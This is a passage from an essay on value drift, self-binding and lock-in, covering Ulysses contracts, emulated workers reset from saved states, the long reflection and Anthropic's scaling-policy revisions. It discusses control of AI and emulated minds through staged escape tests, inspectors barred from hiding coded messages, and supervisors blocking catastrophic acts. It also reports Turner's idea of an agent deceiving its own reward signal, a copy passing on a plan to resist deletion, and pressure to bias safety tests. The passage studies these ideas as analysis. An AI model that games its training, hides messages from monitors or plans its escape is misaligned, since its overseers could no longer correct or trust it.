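Pettigrew prefers a compromise in which the self making the choice uses a weighted average of what all the person's selves value. The result depends heavily on the weights, and neither the young man nor the landowner is a neutral judge of them. Suppose that giving the land away is worth 10 units a year to the young man for five years, and keeping it is worth 2 units a year to the landowner for thirty. If every year counts equally, the landowner wins by 60 to 50, although the young man cares five times as much each year. If the young man's years count one and a half times as much, he wins by 75 to 60.

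### The case for letting values drift

The entry on value drift at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, links to a 2019 essay by Gordon Worley, who thinks it odd to resist value drift at all. Worley argues that a value is a habit of judging certain things good, and that people mistake it for a possession they could lose. Circumstances produce the habit, so it is natural for the habit to change when they do. He would let altruists drift. Most people cannot hold firm in new conditions, and he thinks this protects them from overcommitting before they know what they are doing. He adds that most of us would be troubled to find racists arranging incentives to keep one another racist, so we should be troubled when altruists do something similar. He suspects that much of the worry about drift is attachment to present values and fear of change.

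One reader gave the best answer, arguing at length that this argument would apply to every value anyone has. A person's horror of killing also has causes, and she might have lacked it in other circumstances. If that were a reason not to protect a value, no value would be worth protecting. She can know that her compassion is an accident of evolution and upbringing and still act on it, including by taking steps to keep it. Worley replied that he was making no claim about what anyone should do, but letting altruists drift is also a policy that needs a reason.

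Another reader objected, in effect, only to unendorsed changes in values. This reader argued that someone who changes her mind after hearing a good moral argument has moved closer to what she would value on reflection. This explains much of the appeal of Worley's position, since he was thinking partly of people who revise their values in response to evidence.

His comparison with the racists is a fair warning against pressuring other people. It is less persuasive against someone who chooses to bind herself, because wanting to remain an altruist is also one of her preferences, and Worley asks us to respect people's preferences about their own beliefs. A third reader thought it matters little in practice whether an ordinary person's values last, because one person's values do not control the world. Lasting values matter far more in an AI system with great influence over the future. The Russian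 is in between, since an estate of peasants depends on whether he changes his mind.

### Directives for a recurring illness

Some people with recurrent mental illness already do something like what the Russian did. Someone with bipolar disorder can, while she is well, write a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, that authorises treatment she expects to refuse during an episode. The directive describes the signs that an episode has begun and the treatment she wants when they appear. Dutch mental health law provides for these directives, but their legal force varies by country.

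Imagine a woman who has had three manic episodes. Each began with a week of almost no sleep and several large purchases. Each time, she told her doctors she had never felt better and refused medication. After recovering, she wished they had overruled her. Her case resembles the smoker's, because the illness clouds her judgement. It is also structured like Pettigrew's example, because she returns to her earlier preferences afterwards.

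She has several advantages over the Russian. She has been in the state before, so she can predict from experience what she will say in it. Her sister and her psychiatrist can check whether she has slept. When she recovers, she can tell them whether they did the right thing and rewrite the directive if they did not. The Russian has never been middle-aged, and no symptom marks the onset of cynicism. He also won't recover from it and tell his wife she was right, so if his wife refuses him, she must keep refusing for the rest of his life.

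Doctors can apply even a good directive when they shouldn't. The woman may refuse a drug because of a side effect she discovered after signing. Or she may be irritable because a new baby keeps her awake, and her doctors may mistake this for illness. An independent assessment at the time would reduce the risk of such a mistake. To reduce the risk that the directive is out of date, she would need to review it regularly while she is well.

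### Misleading one's own reward system

While the Russian's defence depends on his wife and Gandhi's on a friend, in 2022 Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, proposed one that an intelligent agent could in principle use alone. He started from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions seem to have led to it. A brain has no direct access to the outside causes of a reward, so it can credit only what it was thinking at the time.

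Turner imagined a villain who ties someone to a chair and stimulates the reward circuits in his brain to turn him into an addict. If the victim could convince himself at that moment that he was saving a puppy's life, the reward would strengthen his altruism. Turner supported this with a gentler case, in which captors blindfold a man and stimulate his tongue electrically so that he believes he is tasting a lollipop. The man wouldn't come to love electrical stimulation, because he wouldn't know it was happening.

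Turner accepted that people probably can't deceive themselves this thoroughly, but he thought that an AI system that could alter its own learning process might. A reader who otherwise liked the idea raised the main objection, which is that the agent has to disconnect its thinking from reality whenever a threatening reward arrives. That could work if such rewards are rare and easy to predict, but an agent that met them every day would always be pretending, which would make it useless. The method also protects only against changes that come from rewards. It would not help an AI system that builds a successor with slightly different values, or one whose values shift because its concepts do.

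Another of Turner's examples shows how ordinary such rewards can be. Alice, an atheist, is dating a religious man named Rick, and part of her wants to please him. She would resist an open plan to convert for his sake, so she instead notices that church is interesting, that going is respectful, and that she can leave if she finds herself being persuaded. Each visit is pleasant, and after enough of them she believes. Her plan to leave depended on noticing that she was being persuaded, which was what she was most likely to miss. A limit of five visits would have been easier to keep, because Alice or a friend could have counted them.

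### Which changes a person can bind against

Precommitment suits changes that a person can foresee and others can recognise when they happen. A manic episode and a sixth pill both meet these conditions. The limit also needs an enforcer whose own values are not changing, such as a psychiatrist, a friend with a box of valuables or an app. Binding is easiest to justify when the change is temporary, because the person can judge afterwards whether she was right to do it.

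A precommitment can protect a single act against a lasting change in values. Once the peasants own the land, it no longer matters to them whether the landowner is still a socialist. But no document could have kept him a socialist, and a plan that requires him to run a school for the peasants for thirty years would need his continued goodwill. A pledge to give a tenth of every future salary also depends on the giver's continued goodwill.

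Slow drift is the hardest case, because it has no definite start and may include things the later self was right to learn. Probably the best a person can do is choose a date or a number in advance, as Gandhi did. For example, a person might agree to reread a statement of their values with an old friend every five years, and to wait six months before abandoning any of them. This would make an unconsidered change less likely and still leave the decision with the later self. But it depends on having a friend who has not drifted the same way, which a simulated philosopher alone for ten thousand years would not have.

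## Emulated workers restored from a saved copy

An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Because a saved computer file does not change, an emulation could be restored to exactly the state it was in when it was saved, whereas a friend who checks someone's values every five years may drift along with her. Nobody can build an emulation yet, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, allow that detailed ones may be decades away, if they ever come.

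Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how saved states could keep an emulation's values fixed. Operators would test the emulation's motives, save its state, and run copies for a short time. They would then reset each copy by replacing it with a fresh one from the same file. No copy would run long enough for experience to change its values.

### Testing, copying and deleting

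Shulman first considered productivity. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. An operator could save an emulation while it was rested and interested, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

The same method could produce workers with trusted motives. Shulman suggested exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A tester could offer one copy a bribe or an apparent chance to escape, then repeat the scene with small variations on other copies that don't remember it. Employers can't repeat a test this way on human workers. Every later copy starts with the motives that the testers examined.

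The tests would have to be very good, though. If 1,000 varied temptations produce no betrayal, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, provided the tests resemble what later copies will meet. But Shulman imagined running billions of copies, and a rate of 0.3% could mean three million betrayals per billion copies. Copies of one mind also share its weaknesses, so a situation the testers forgot to stage might corrupt all of them at once.

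The emulation must also consent to deletion. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each member was ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims. He thought some people already had suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Someone who thinks she survives might regard deleting a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking.

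Others might consider each deletion a death but accept it, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Shulman expected the best candidates to combine useful skills with some mixture of these attitudes, which training could then strengthen. If it did, the saved values would already differ from the volunteer's, and the reset would preserve the trained values.

### Police and treaty inspectors

Copies of one tested state could staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force. Shulman pointed out that there might be one such officer for every other resident. They could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or uphold a liberal constitution, and replacing them regularly with fresh copies would prevent ideological drift.

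He also applied the idea to treaties. Two countries that agree to restrict a dangerous technology but do not trust each other could form inspection teams from copies of both countries' emulations. The teams would work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members would see the same incoming information. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide coded messages in them, but each member would have an independent way to raise the alarm.

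The operators regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so the inspectors forget what they have seen. A country can then admit them with less fear that they will pass its military secrets to a rival. Forgetting would be useful for this purpose even if nobody's values ever drifted.

Shulman warned that the same ability could be used to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Human regimes depend on officials who grow old and tired, and who talk to their neighbours. A human prison guard might begin to pity the prisoners in his second year and refuse to go on. An emulated guard who is reset every week would never reach that point, even if his original self would have approved of the change. Resets could preserve cruel values as reliably as decent ones, depending on which values the people in charge choose to save.

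Resets also don't prevent drift caused by competition. Shulman expected that, in an unregulated market, people would copy emulations until wages fell to the cost of running them. Groups whose members accepted deletion would then outbid the rest. Some groups might alter their software to raise output, even at the risk of insanity or changed values, and competition could force others to follow. The values of the whole population could therefore shift even though each saved copy stayed the same.

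He suggested choosing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, in the hope that they would coordinate to restrain this competition. That may be the best order available. But the coordination he described relies on the same incorruptible inspectors and police, so someone would have to be confident in their saved values before giving them that much power.

### A year of research in fifty-two lives

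Tasks that take an hour suit this method well. Research is harder to do this way, because a researcher has to build on what she learned earlier. Suppose a laboratory wants Mira, an emulated biologist, to spend a subjective year developing a vaccine. It runs 52 copies of her, one after another. Each lives for a week and works for 50 hours before the laboratory deletes her.

If nothing passes between the copies, the second Mira reads the same papers as the first, and the laboratory gets one week's work 52 times. Each copy therefore has to leave notes that include her results and code, the approaches that failed and why, the promises she made to colleagues, and her opinion of what to try next.

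Suppose each week's notes take an hour to read. The eleventh Mira spends ten hours catching up, and the fifty-first spends her whole week reading. Over the year, the copies have only 1,275 of their 2,600 hours left for new work. The laboratory could instead limit the notes to five hours' reading, which leaves about 2,350 hours. But each Mira then has to decide what her successors don't need to know, and she may leave out an odd result that would have mattered in month nine.

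Some of what she learns can't be written down in notes. After months of studying a protein, a biologist may sense that a result looks wrong before she can explain why. For longer jobs, Shulman suggested taking new "snapshots" once a copy had learned what the work required, and starting later copies from those. The new snapshots preserve her skill along with every other change that the learning caused in her.

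Drift can return by either route. For example, Mira might become irritated around week 20 with the safety board, which keeps delaying her experiments. She writes that its objections are never serious and that it is best to send it as little as possible. The next Mira starts out respecting the board, but she finds this advice written in her own style by someone whose judgement she has every reason to trust. She may adopt the contempt without having had the experiences that led to it, and then add a complaint of her own.

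The coin-toss model of drift gives a rough idea of how far Mira's values might move. It assumes that each week of life moves them one unit in a random direction. The table shows their typical distance from her original values at the end of the year if the notes also pass some share of each copy's shift on to the next copy.

| Arrangement | Memories the last copy starts with | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
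| One Mira works all year | 51 weeks | 7.2 units |
| Weekly resets, and the notes carry no values | None | 1 unit |
| Weekly resets, and the notes pass on half of each shift | None | 1.2 units |
| Weekly resets, and the notes pass on nine-tenths | None | 2.3 units |
| A new saved state every 13 weeks, and the notes carry no values | 3 weeks | 2 units |

Each reset therefore moves the worker's values back toward those of the saved copy, and the notes determine how far. If the notes pass on nine-tenths of each shift, the reset removes a tenth of the distance each week, which still limits the drift. If the notes passed on all of it, the resets would have no effect on her values.

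The new saved states look fairly safe in the table because the laboratory makes only three and takes them from ordinary copies. But Shulman also proposed trying different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. If the laboratory picks the best of 1,000 each time, the best performer will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between performance and caring less about safety, each choice moves the template about one unit toward caring less, even if nobody in the laboratory wants a careless biologist. After 50 generations, the template has moved nearly 50 units, compared with about 7 for a random walk.

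The central trade-off is between learning and stability. If the laboratory lets only data, code and results that others can check pass between copies, it keeps out most opinions but also loses the judgement that makes a year of experience valuable. This rule would matter little for Armstrong's theorem-proving copies, but a police officer learning whom to trust could pass on almost nothing.

Some compromises seem worthwhile. The laboratory should keep the first saved state permanently and repeat the loyalty tests on every new one, comparing it with the original as well as the previous one. It could also ask a fresh Mira, uninvolved in the project, to read the notes and mark anything that surprises her. She would catch the advice about the safety board more easily than a copy in week 40. Human reviewers would struggle to keep up, because at a thousand times normal speed each week would last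 about ten minutes and the whole year less than nine hours.

Someone also has to watch for notes about the resets. A Mira who decides on her last day that she wants to live can't escape in time, but she can leave her successors the start of a plan.

### Hanson's doubts about superorganisms

Shulman drew heavily on Robin Hanson's work on economies of emulations. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, questions whether the benefits of shared values would exceed their costs. He thought Shulman was picturing values as something like a small file, so that installing the same one everywhere would cost no more than installing different ones. But nobody knows whether the values of a large mind separate neatly from its other parts. If those other parts adapt to different circumstances, the mind's values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

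He also cited history as a reason for doubt. Brains, teams and firms share values much more than nations or species do, even though large-scale coordination would bring huge gains, especially in war. He added that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. He thought Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than today's, and he saw no reason to expect one to encompass civilisation.

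Hanson objected that the brief copies would reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A firm that keeps returning to a single saved state ends up with a worker who is good on average but worse at each task than the best specialist. Mira's laboratory has the same problem over time, since it can't combine 52 weeks of experience unless someone lives through them.

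He also thought that making human minds much more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams.

Finally, Hanson argued that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains cheaply. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to stop when it could no longer pay to run. This would favour emulations who accept such terms peacefully, but would not require devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by copies of other people.

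These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over an economy, but they are weaker objections to the narrower use of resets against drift. A contract can specify when an inspector stops work, but it can't keep her from becoming sympathetic to one side while she works, and enforcing it requires someone the parties already trust. Treaty inspection is also repetitive enough that a lack of innovation may be tolerable. One of Hanson's readers added that the members of a superorganism don't have to agree on much, as long as most of them value the group's needs, as defined by its commanders, above their own lives. A dictator would also test for this kind of loyalty, which would be easier to test for than a whole set of values.

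### Creating minds in order to delete them

Bradley and Saad argue that this kind of treatment would wrong the emulation. In their thought experiment, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind tests her in staged escapes, erases her memory after bad choices, and returns her to her most productive states. It finds that she does much of its paperwork best when she believes she has just napped and is starting work after a nice holiday.

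By ordinary moral standards, destroying a person seriously wrongs her unless there is a special excuse. OpenMind might plead self-defence, since an untested emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that most of the deleted Emmas threatened nobody at the time, and that the company created whatever danger there was. Keeping backups might prevent some wrongful destruction, but it would not solve the problem, because it would create more minds for someone else's purposes and someone would have to make sure that nobody ever destroyed the backups.

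A natural defence for Shulman is that Emma consents, but Bradley and Saad raise several difficulties with this. Emma can't agree in advance to the process that shapes her into someone who agrees. She also can't give informed consent while the company deceives her about whether she is in a test. And even if she consents at one stage, she may not consent after further changes.

Shulman's proposal does better on the first two points if the emulation is a copy of one real person. Before anyone scanned her brain, Mira could have agreed to the staged tests and the deletions. But the Mira who exists on Sunday evening may want to go on living. Her position would then be like that of Parfit's landowner, and arguably worse, because he loses only an estate. A deleted copy, unlike a patient who recovers from a manic episode, can't say afterwards whether the arrangement was right.

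Perhaps the testers could find someone who would stay willing to the end. Even then, Bradley and Saad doubt that her treatment would be acceptable, partly because creating a willing servant may deny her the chance to reflect on her values and change them. This objection applies especially to resets, because their purpose is to deny her that chance.

It is also uncertain whether emulations would be conscious. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1% probability that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would mean her treatment needs to be justified. At the scale Shulman imagined, a billion deletions, each with a 1% chance of killing a person, would amount to ten million expected deaths.

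Some views of personal identity make deletion seem less serious. *What counts as death* defends "constant replacement", and its author feels that his self of ten years ago was a different person whose memories he has. Someone who thinks this way may not mind that a particular copy ends. But if Mira and her copies are different people, it is harder to see how she could consent for them, the same problem Beck found with Parfit's Russian.

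*Imagining yourself as a digital person* suggests a kinder arrangement, in which temporary copies finish their task and retire to a pleasant virtual life that runs very slowly, so that each needs little computing. The laboratory would still start each week with a fresh Mira, and drift in the retired copies would matter much less. But the computing bill would grow as retired copies accumulated. If they ran at a hundredth of a worker's speed, those from one year would together use about half as much computing as one worker, and those from ten years about five times as much. In a market like the one Shulman described, a firm that paid for this would be at a disadvantage against one that deleted its copies.

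### A copy that keeps running

An emulation who is never reset could learn as much as she liked, but her original would have to rely on her goodwill. Cole Wyeth is fairly optimistic about this in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He takes emulation as evidence that a more intelligent agent can share the aims of a less intelligent one, since a fast copy of him would still want to protect his family and friends. Brain scanning may not be possible in time, so he suggests training an AI from scratch to imitate one person, using recordings of that person's brain and behaviour.

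Wyeth divides his claim in two. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. If such an emulation became all-powerful, it would protect the original and would not want any successor to harm her. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts as an agent of what the original wanted before the copying. Wyeth is confident of the weak claim but thinks the strong one is approximately true of only some people.

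Wyeth concedes that torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and that running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. He also says that, without deliberate countermeasures, a copy made once would tend to drift from its original's state of mind. It would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals, let alone share them. He suspects that under most conditions the alignment eventually breaks down, leaving only weak alignment or perhaps something worse.

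One reader commented that he was pretty sure his values had changed in ten years, and that he expected a copy that ran much faster to diverge quickly because its experience would be so different. Conversations with people would bore it, for example. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change, so the divergence need not be bad. He also felt protective towards his self of ten or fifteen years ago, and could not imagine wanting that person dead.

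The reader replied that people approve of the values they now hold. He guessed that this tautology accounted for about 70% of the apparent endorsement, a habit of justifying one's past decisions for 20%, and real agreement by the earlier self for only 10%. He could easily imagine becoming someone, after hundreds of years, whom his present self would find horrifying. Wyeth insisted that his past self did endorse him. When the reader suggested that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted more sweets and toys, Wyeth said he had wanted to play with swords and still did. He added that adult minds are much more stable than children's. The reader agreed that preferences grow steadier with age, but said they still change over decades and that people are bad at predicting how.

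The reader is right about the strong claim. It requires the emulation to serve what the original wanted, so only the original's approval counts, and a changed copy can't give it. Wyeth's answer is a better defence of the weak claim, which is about how the later mind feels about the earlier one. His affection for his younger self is direct evidence of that, although it covers fifteen years of ordinary human life, which an emulation running a hundred times faster than its original would live through in under two months.

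Wyeth suggested emulating more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together against any who proved dangerous. Another reader worried that owners of private servers could secretly do whatever they liked to the emulations on them, and that emulations with no power to rebel could not count on governments to protect them. Wyeth thought there would be time to plan for this before the technology arrived.

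Saved states could also help with the disagreement about endorsement. People can only guess what their younger selves would have thought of them. If Wyeth's copy had been saved at the start, someone could restore it, introduce it to the copy that had run for a century, and ask whether it accepted the change. The restored copy would need a full account of how the change happened, preferably from someone other than the later copy, which might have become more persuasive over the century.

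## Asking a society to wait

Some philosophers want humanity to spend many generations deciding what to do with its future, which means trusting people who have not yet been born to keep to the task. A laboratory could restore an old copy of an emulated worker and ask what she thinks of her successor, but nobody can restore an earlier generation to ask whether it accepts what its descendants have become.

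The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done most to promote the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, puts off irreversible choices while it works out what is valuable. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a very low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only afterwards sets about fulfilling its potential. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which gives spreading to the stars as an example of a decision that might be worth delaying in this way.

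Estimates of the length of the wait vary enormously. Ord wrote of centuries or more, the institute's agenda mentions perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill spoke in a 2018 interview of perhaps a million. The argument for accepting such delays is that they are short compared with what might follow. If intelligent life could last a trillion years, a million years of thought would take up a millionth of that time.

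### What later generations would have to do

People would still raise children and cure diseases during the reflection, but they would have to refrain from some things they could do and might badly want to do. None of them would have agreed to this. Parfit's Russian at least restricted the use of an inheritance he expected to receive himself, whereas the founders of a long reflection would restrict what strangers could do.

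Later generations would also have to keep listening to arguments against whatever most of them had come to believe, including arguments for ending the wait.

The long reflection would also require every faction to wait. If one group sends out ships to settle other stars, nobody may be able to call them back. This makes the long reflection more fragile than a charity pledge, since Giving What We Can could lose half its donors and still plan around average donor behavior.

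Suppose each generation lasts 25 years and has a 99% chance of keeping to the agreement. The agreement then has an 89% chance of lasting 300 years, but less than a 2% chance of lasting 10,000. The risk of a breach also grows with the number of groups able to act. If 200 groups could launch ships, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given generation, the chance of at least one launch in that generation would be 18%.

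### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), arguing that irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government much more intrusive than one that only had to stop nuclear wars and pandemics.

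He also thought that waiting would change people. After generations in a static world devoted to discussing values, many would come to see that world as ideal. If ending the wait required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, which would close off the options it was meant to preserve.

In the discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender attributed the dispute to a difference in values. On this view, Hanson would probably agree that a long reflection makes the future better by present standards, but that isn't his goal. The defender cited *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of emulations, which describes a future with little of what people value today without treating it as undesirable. This may explain why Hanson sees little benefit in a long reflection, but it doesn't answer his objections, because a world government that never lets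 the reflection end would be a disaster by MacAskill's standards too.

Another participant in the online debate thought a long wait was unlikely but possible, because people are strongly biased towards the status quo and technology once barely changed for tens of thousands of years. But Stone Age toolmakers had no spacecraft to turn down, so their example shows that a society can go a long time without changing much, not that it can decline to use a power it has.

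A better reply is to shorten the list of forbidden choices. People might postpone only a handful, such as settling other star systems or giving permanent power to one government, and let everything else change. Hanson allowed that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The disagreement is then about how many areas and for how long, and postponing a few choices for a few centuries is a much more modest proposal than waiting a million years.

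### Cultural drift

In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Quillette*, Hanson set out a broader worry, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that for most of history, humanity consisted of thousands of small cultures. A culture whose norms served it badly tended to shrink, lose wars or copy its neighbours, so the norms that lasted were mostly ones that helped people survive. Today there are only a few large cultures, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of bad norms. Conditions also change faster, and activists deliberately change norms that people used to inherit. His main example of a harmful result is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level that keeps a population steady.

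In the anchor model, selection used to pull norms back towards whatever kept a group alive. That pull has weakened, while the forces pushing norms away have grown stronger. A long reflection would make this worse, since it would put all of humanity in one protected conversation for a very long time. Its defenders are relying on argument to pull norms back, as selection once did.

Hanson judges norms by whether they help a culture last, rather than by whether people would endorse them. A norm could spread because its followers have more children, and still horrify the previous generation. People might also knowingly accept a smaller population in exchange for freer lives. But his argument does set a minimum requirement, because a society has to survive long enough to finish reflecting.

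### Whether people would end up agreeing

If good arguments eventually lead everyone to the same values, it matters less how much people's values change along the way. Christiano hoped for something like this from his simulated thinker, but MacAskill has become doubtful that it would happen to a society. In the 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Fin Moorhouse thought it unlikely that most people, given time and freedom to think, would both find the right moral view and be moved to act on it.

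If there is no moral truth independent of what people value, people who start with different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones. Even if there is such a truth, people may recognise it and still care more about something else. Agreement today is weak evidence of future agreement, because people with different final aims often want the same means, such as health and safety. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants nature left alone may both pay for malaria nets but would disagree completely about what to do with an empty planet.

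Moorhouse and MacAskill see more hope in bargaining. If groups want different things, each might get most of what it wants by giving up what it cares about less. This can go wrong if someone tries to win concessions by threatening to create what others hate most, or if one group already has all the power and so has no need to bargain. On this view, a reflection could succeed without consensus, but several groups would have to stay strong enough to make deals, and they would then also be strong enough to act first.

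### Holding a goal fixed for a million years

The opposite remedy for drift is to prevent values from changing. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make this technologically feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They think an institution with AGI could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will want to build such an institution.

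The institution first needs a reliable record of its goal, which might be to make decisions democratically, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, to uphold reverence for a religion, or to do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. If that record is a written constitution, people will argue about how it applies to cases its drafters never imagined. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind, either an emulation or a newly designed AI, and later officials could ask it about each new case.

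Digital error correction would keep the record intact. Suppose the institution holds 21 copies, each bit of each copy has a 0.1% chance of flipping in a year, and a machine compares the copies annually and restores the majority version. A bit is lost only if at least 11 copies of it flip in the same year. For a file of a million billion bits, the chance that any bit is wrong after a million years is about one in three million. This assumes the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart. A global catastrophe or deliberate sabotage could still destroy them all.

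Next, the institution needs staff who will act on the record. Human officials also want status and long lives. AI systems could replace them if someone works out how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this can be done with enough time and effort, partly because developers can test an AI in many simulated emergencies and may learn to read its thoughts. If it proves impossible, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so the present situation would not last either.

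Even with a perfect record, the staff can drift, because AI systems have to learn about new circumstances and learning may shift their values, as Hanson warned about emulations. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies with the original values, a version of the resets Shulman proposed for emulated workers. It would brief several copies in different ways, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and have them discuss the decision. Where systems need years of experience, less experienced ones could supervise them. The supervisors might not understand everything the experienced systems did, but they could block anything catastrophic.

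A majority vote would protect against random drift. If each of 11 systems independently has a 10% chance of having drifted towards the wrong answer, the chance that most of them have is about 0.03%. But a vote is useless if the same persuasive argument has moved all 11 towards the wrong answer.

A cautious institution could respond by keeping such arguments away from its AI systems. At the extreme, it would forbid any reasoning that might change values, which would end progress in philosophy. It would then halt technological and social change so that it never faced a case its original values couldn't settle.

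Finally, it would have to survive. If it began with unchallenged military and economic power, it could spread copies of everything it needed across the Earth and later to other planets. Loyal AI systems could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival of similar strength or leaving to colonise space.

Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They also name outside threats, including a more powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources. An institution that halted technology too soon might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. They also say that all institutions willing to do serious philosophy might converge on similar behaviour, in which case only those that refused to do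 it could hold on to an arbitrary goal.

Lock-in might happen without anyone planning it. Values change now in large part because new generations arrive, new technologies are invented and values compete with one another. They could settle if people stopped dying, technology stopped advancing and AI systems could serve any goal equally well.

### Choosing between drift and lock-in

Most of the great powers of 1900 denied women the vote and ruled colonies by force. If they had built such an institution and it had stayed perfectly faithful, it would enforce those arrangements for a million years. The values that developed over the next century led to terrible crimes as well as improvements, but people could turn against some of the crimes and keep many of the improvements. A regime strict enough to stop all change could therefore be worse than the change it prevents, because it would preserve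 unnoticed mistakes and silence the people most likely to notice them.

This argument depends on drift being reversible, and it may not always be. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI drifts for a while and then permanently keeps whatever values it has at that point. A society's values could also become fixed if one faction gained lasting control at a bad moment. *AGI and Lock-in* treats stability as both a danger and a possible protection, since liberal democracy may need some stability to survive for long.

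In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people may have to lock in a few institutions, such as free debate and limits on any one group's power, to prevent anyone from permanently fixing humanity's values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a design that might suit such institutions, which would resist every source of change except the decisions of certain people. If those people were the whole population, the outcome of the debate would remain open under fixed rules.

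A long reflection would be hard to enforce. To stop a faction from acting first, someone would have to prevent it from building dangerous weapons, setting up a rival power or leaving for space, which are the same things a permanent regime would watch for. That enforcer would have nearly all the power it needed to end the reflection and impose its own values. Fixing a few rules still looks better than fixing everything or nothing, but it relies on a powerful organisation to hold back when it has strong reasons not to. AI developers have recently promised similar restraint on a much smaller scale.

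### A pledge that lasted 29 months

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted AI models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not meet the precautions for the next level. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

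Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not judge its own models against a baseline that included rivals' dangerous ones, because that could start a race to the bottom. The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

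Christiano, who devised the simulated philosopher, also helped develop the general idea of such policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he argued that they made a pause more likely if companies could not add protections quickly enough, but that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

The pledge was a weak precommitment. Parfit's Russian needed his wife's consent to revoke his document, but Anthropic's board only had to consult the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy.

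Anthropic widened the exceptions to its pledge before dropping it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the second version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic had previously started with strong future safeguards that it might relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place.

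Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

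Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, explained it with a different emphasis. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, so he felt enormous pressure to find that models had not reached them. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A pledge that takes effect only when a test has a bad result creates a motive to bias the test, much as training biased the detector in Clymer and his co-authors' toy model.

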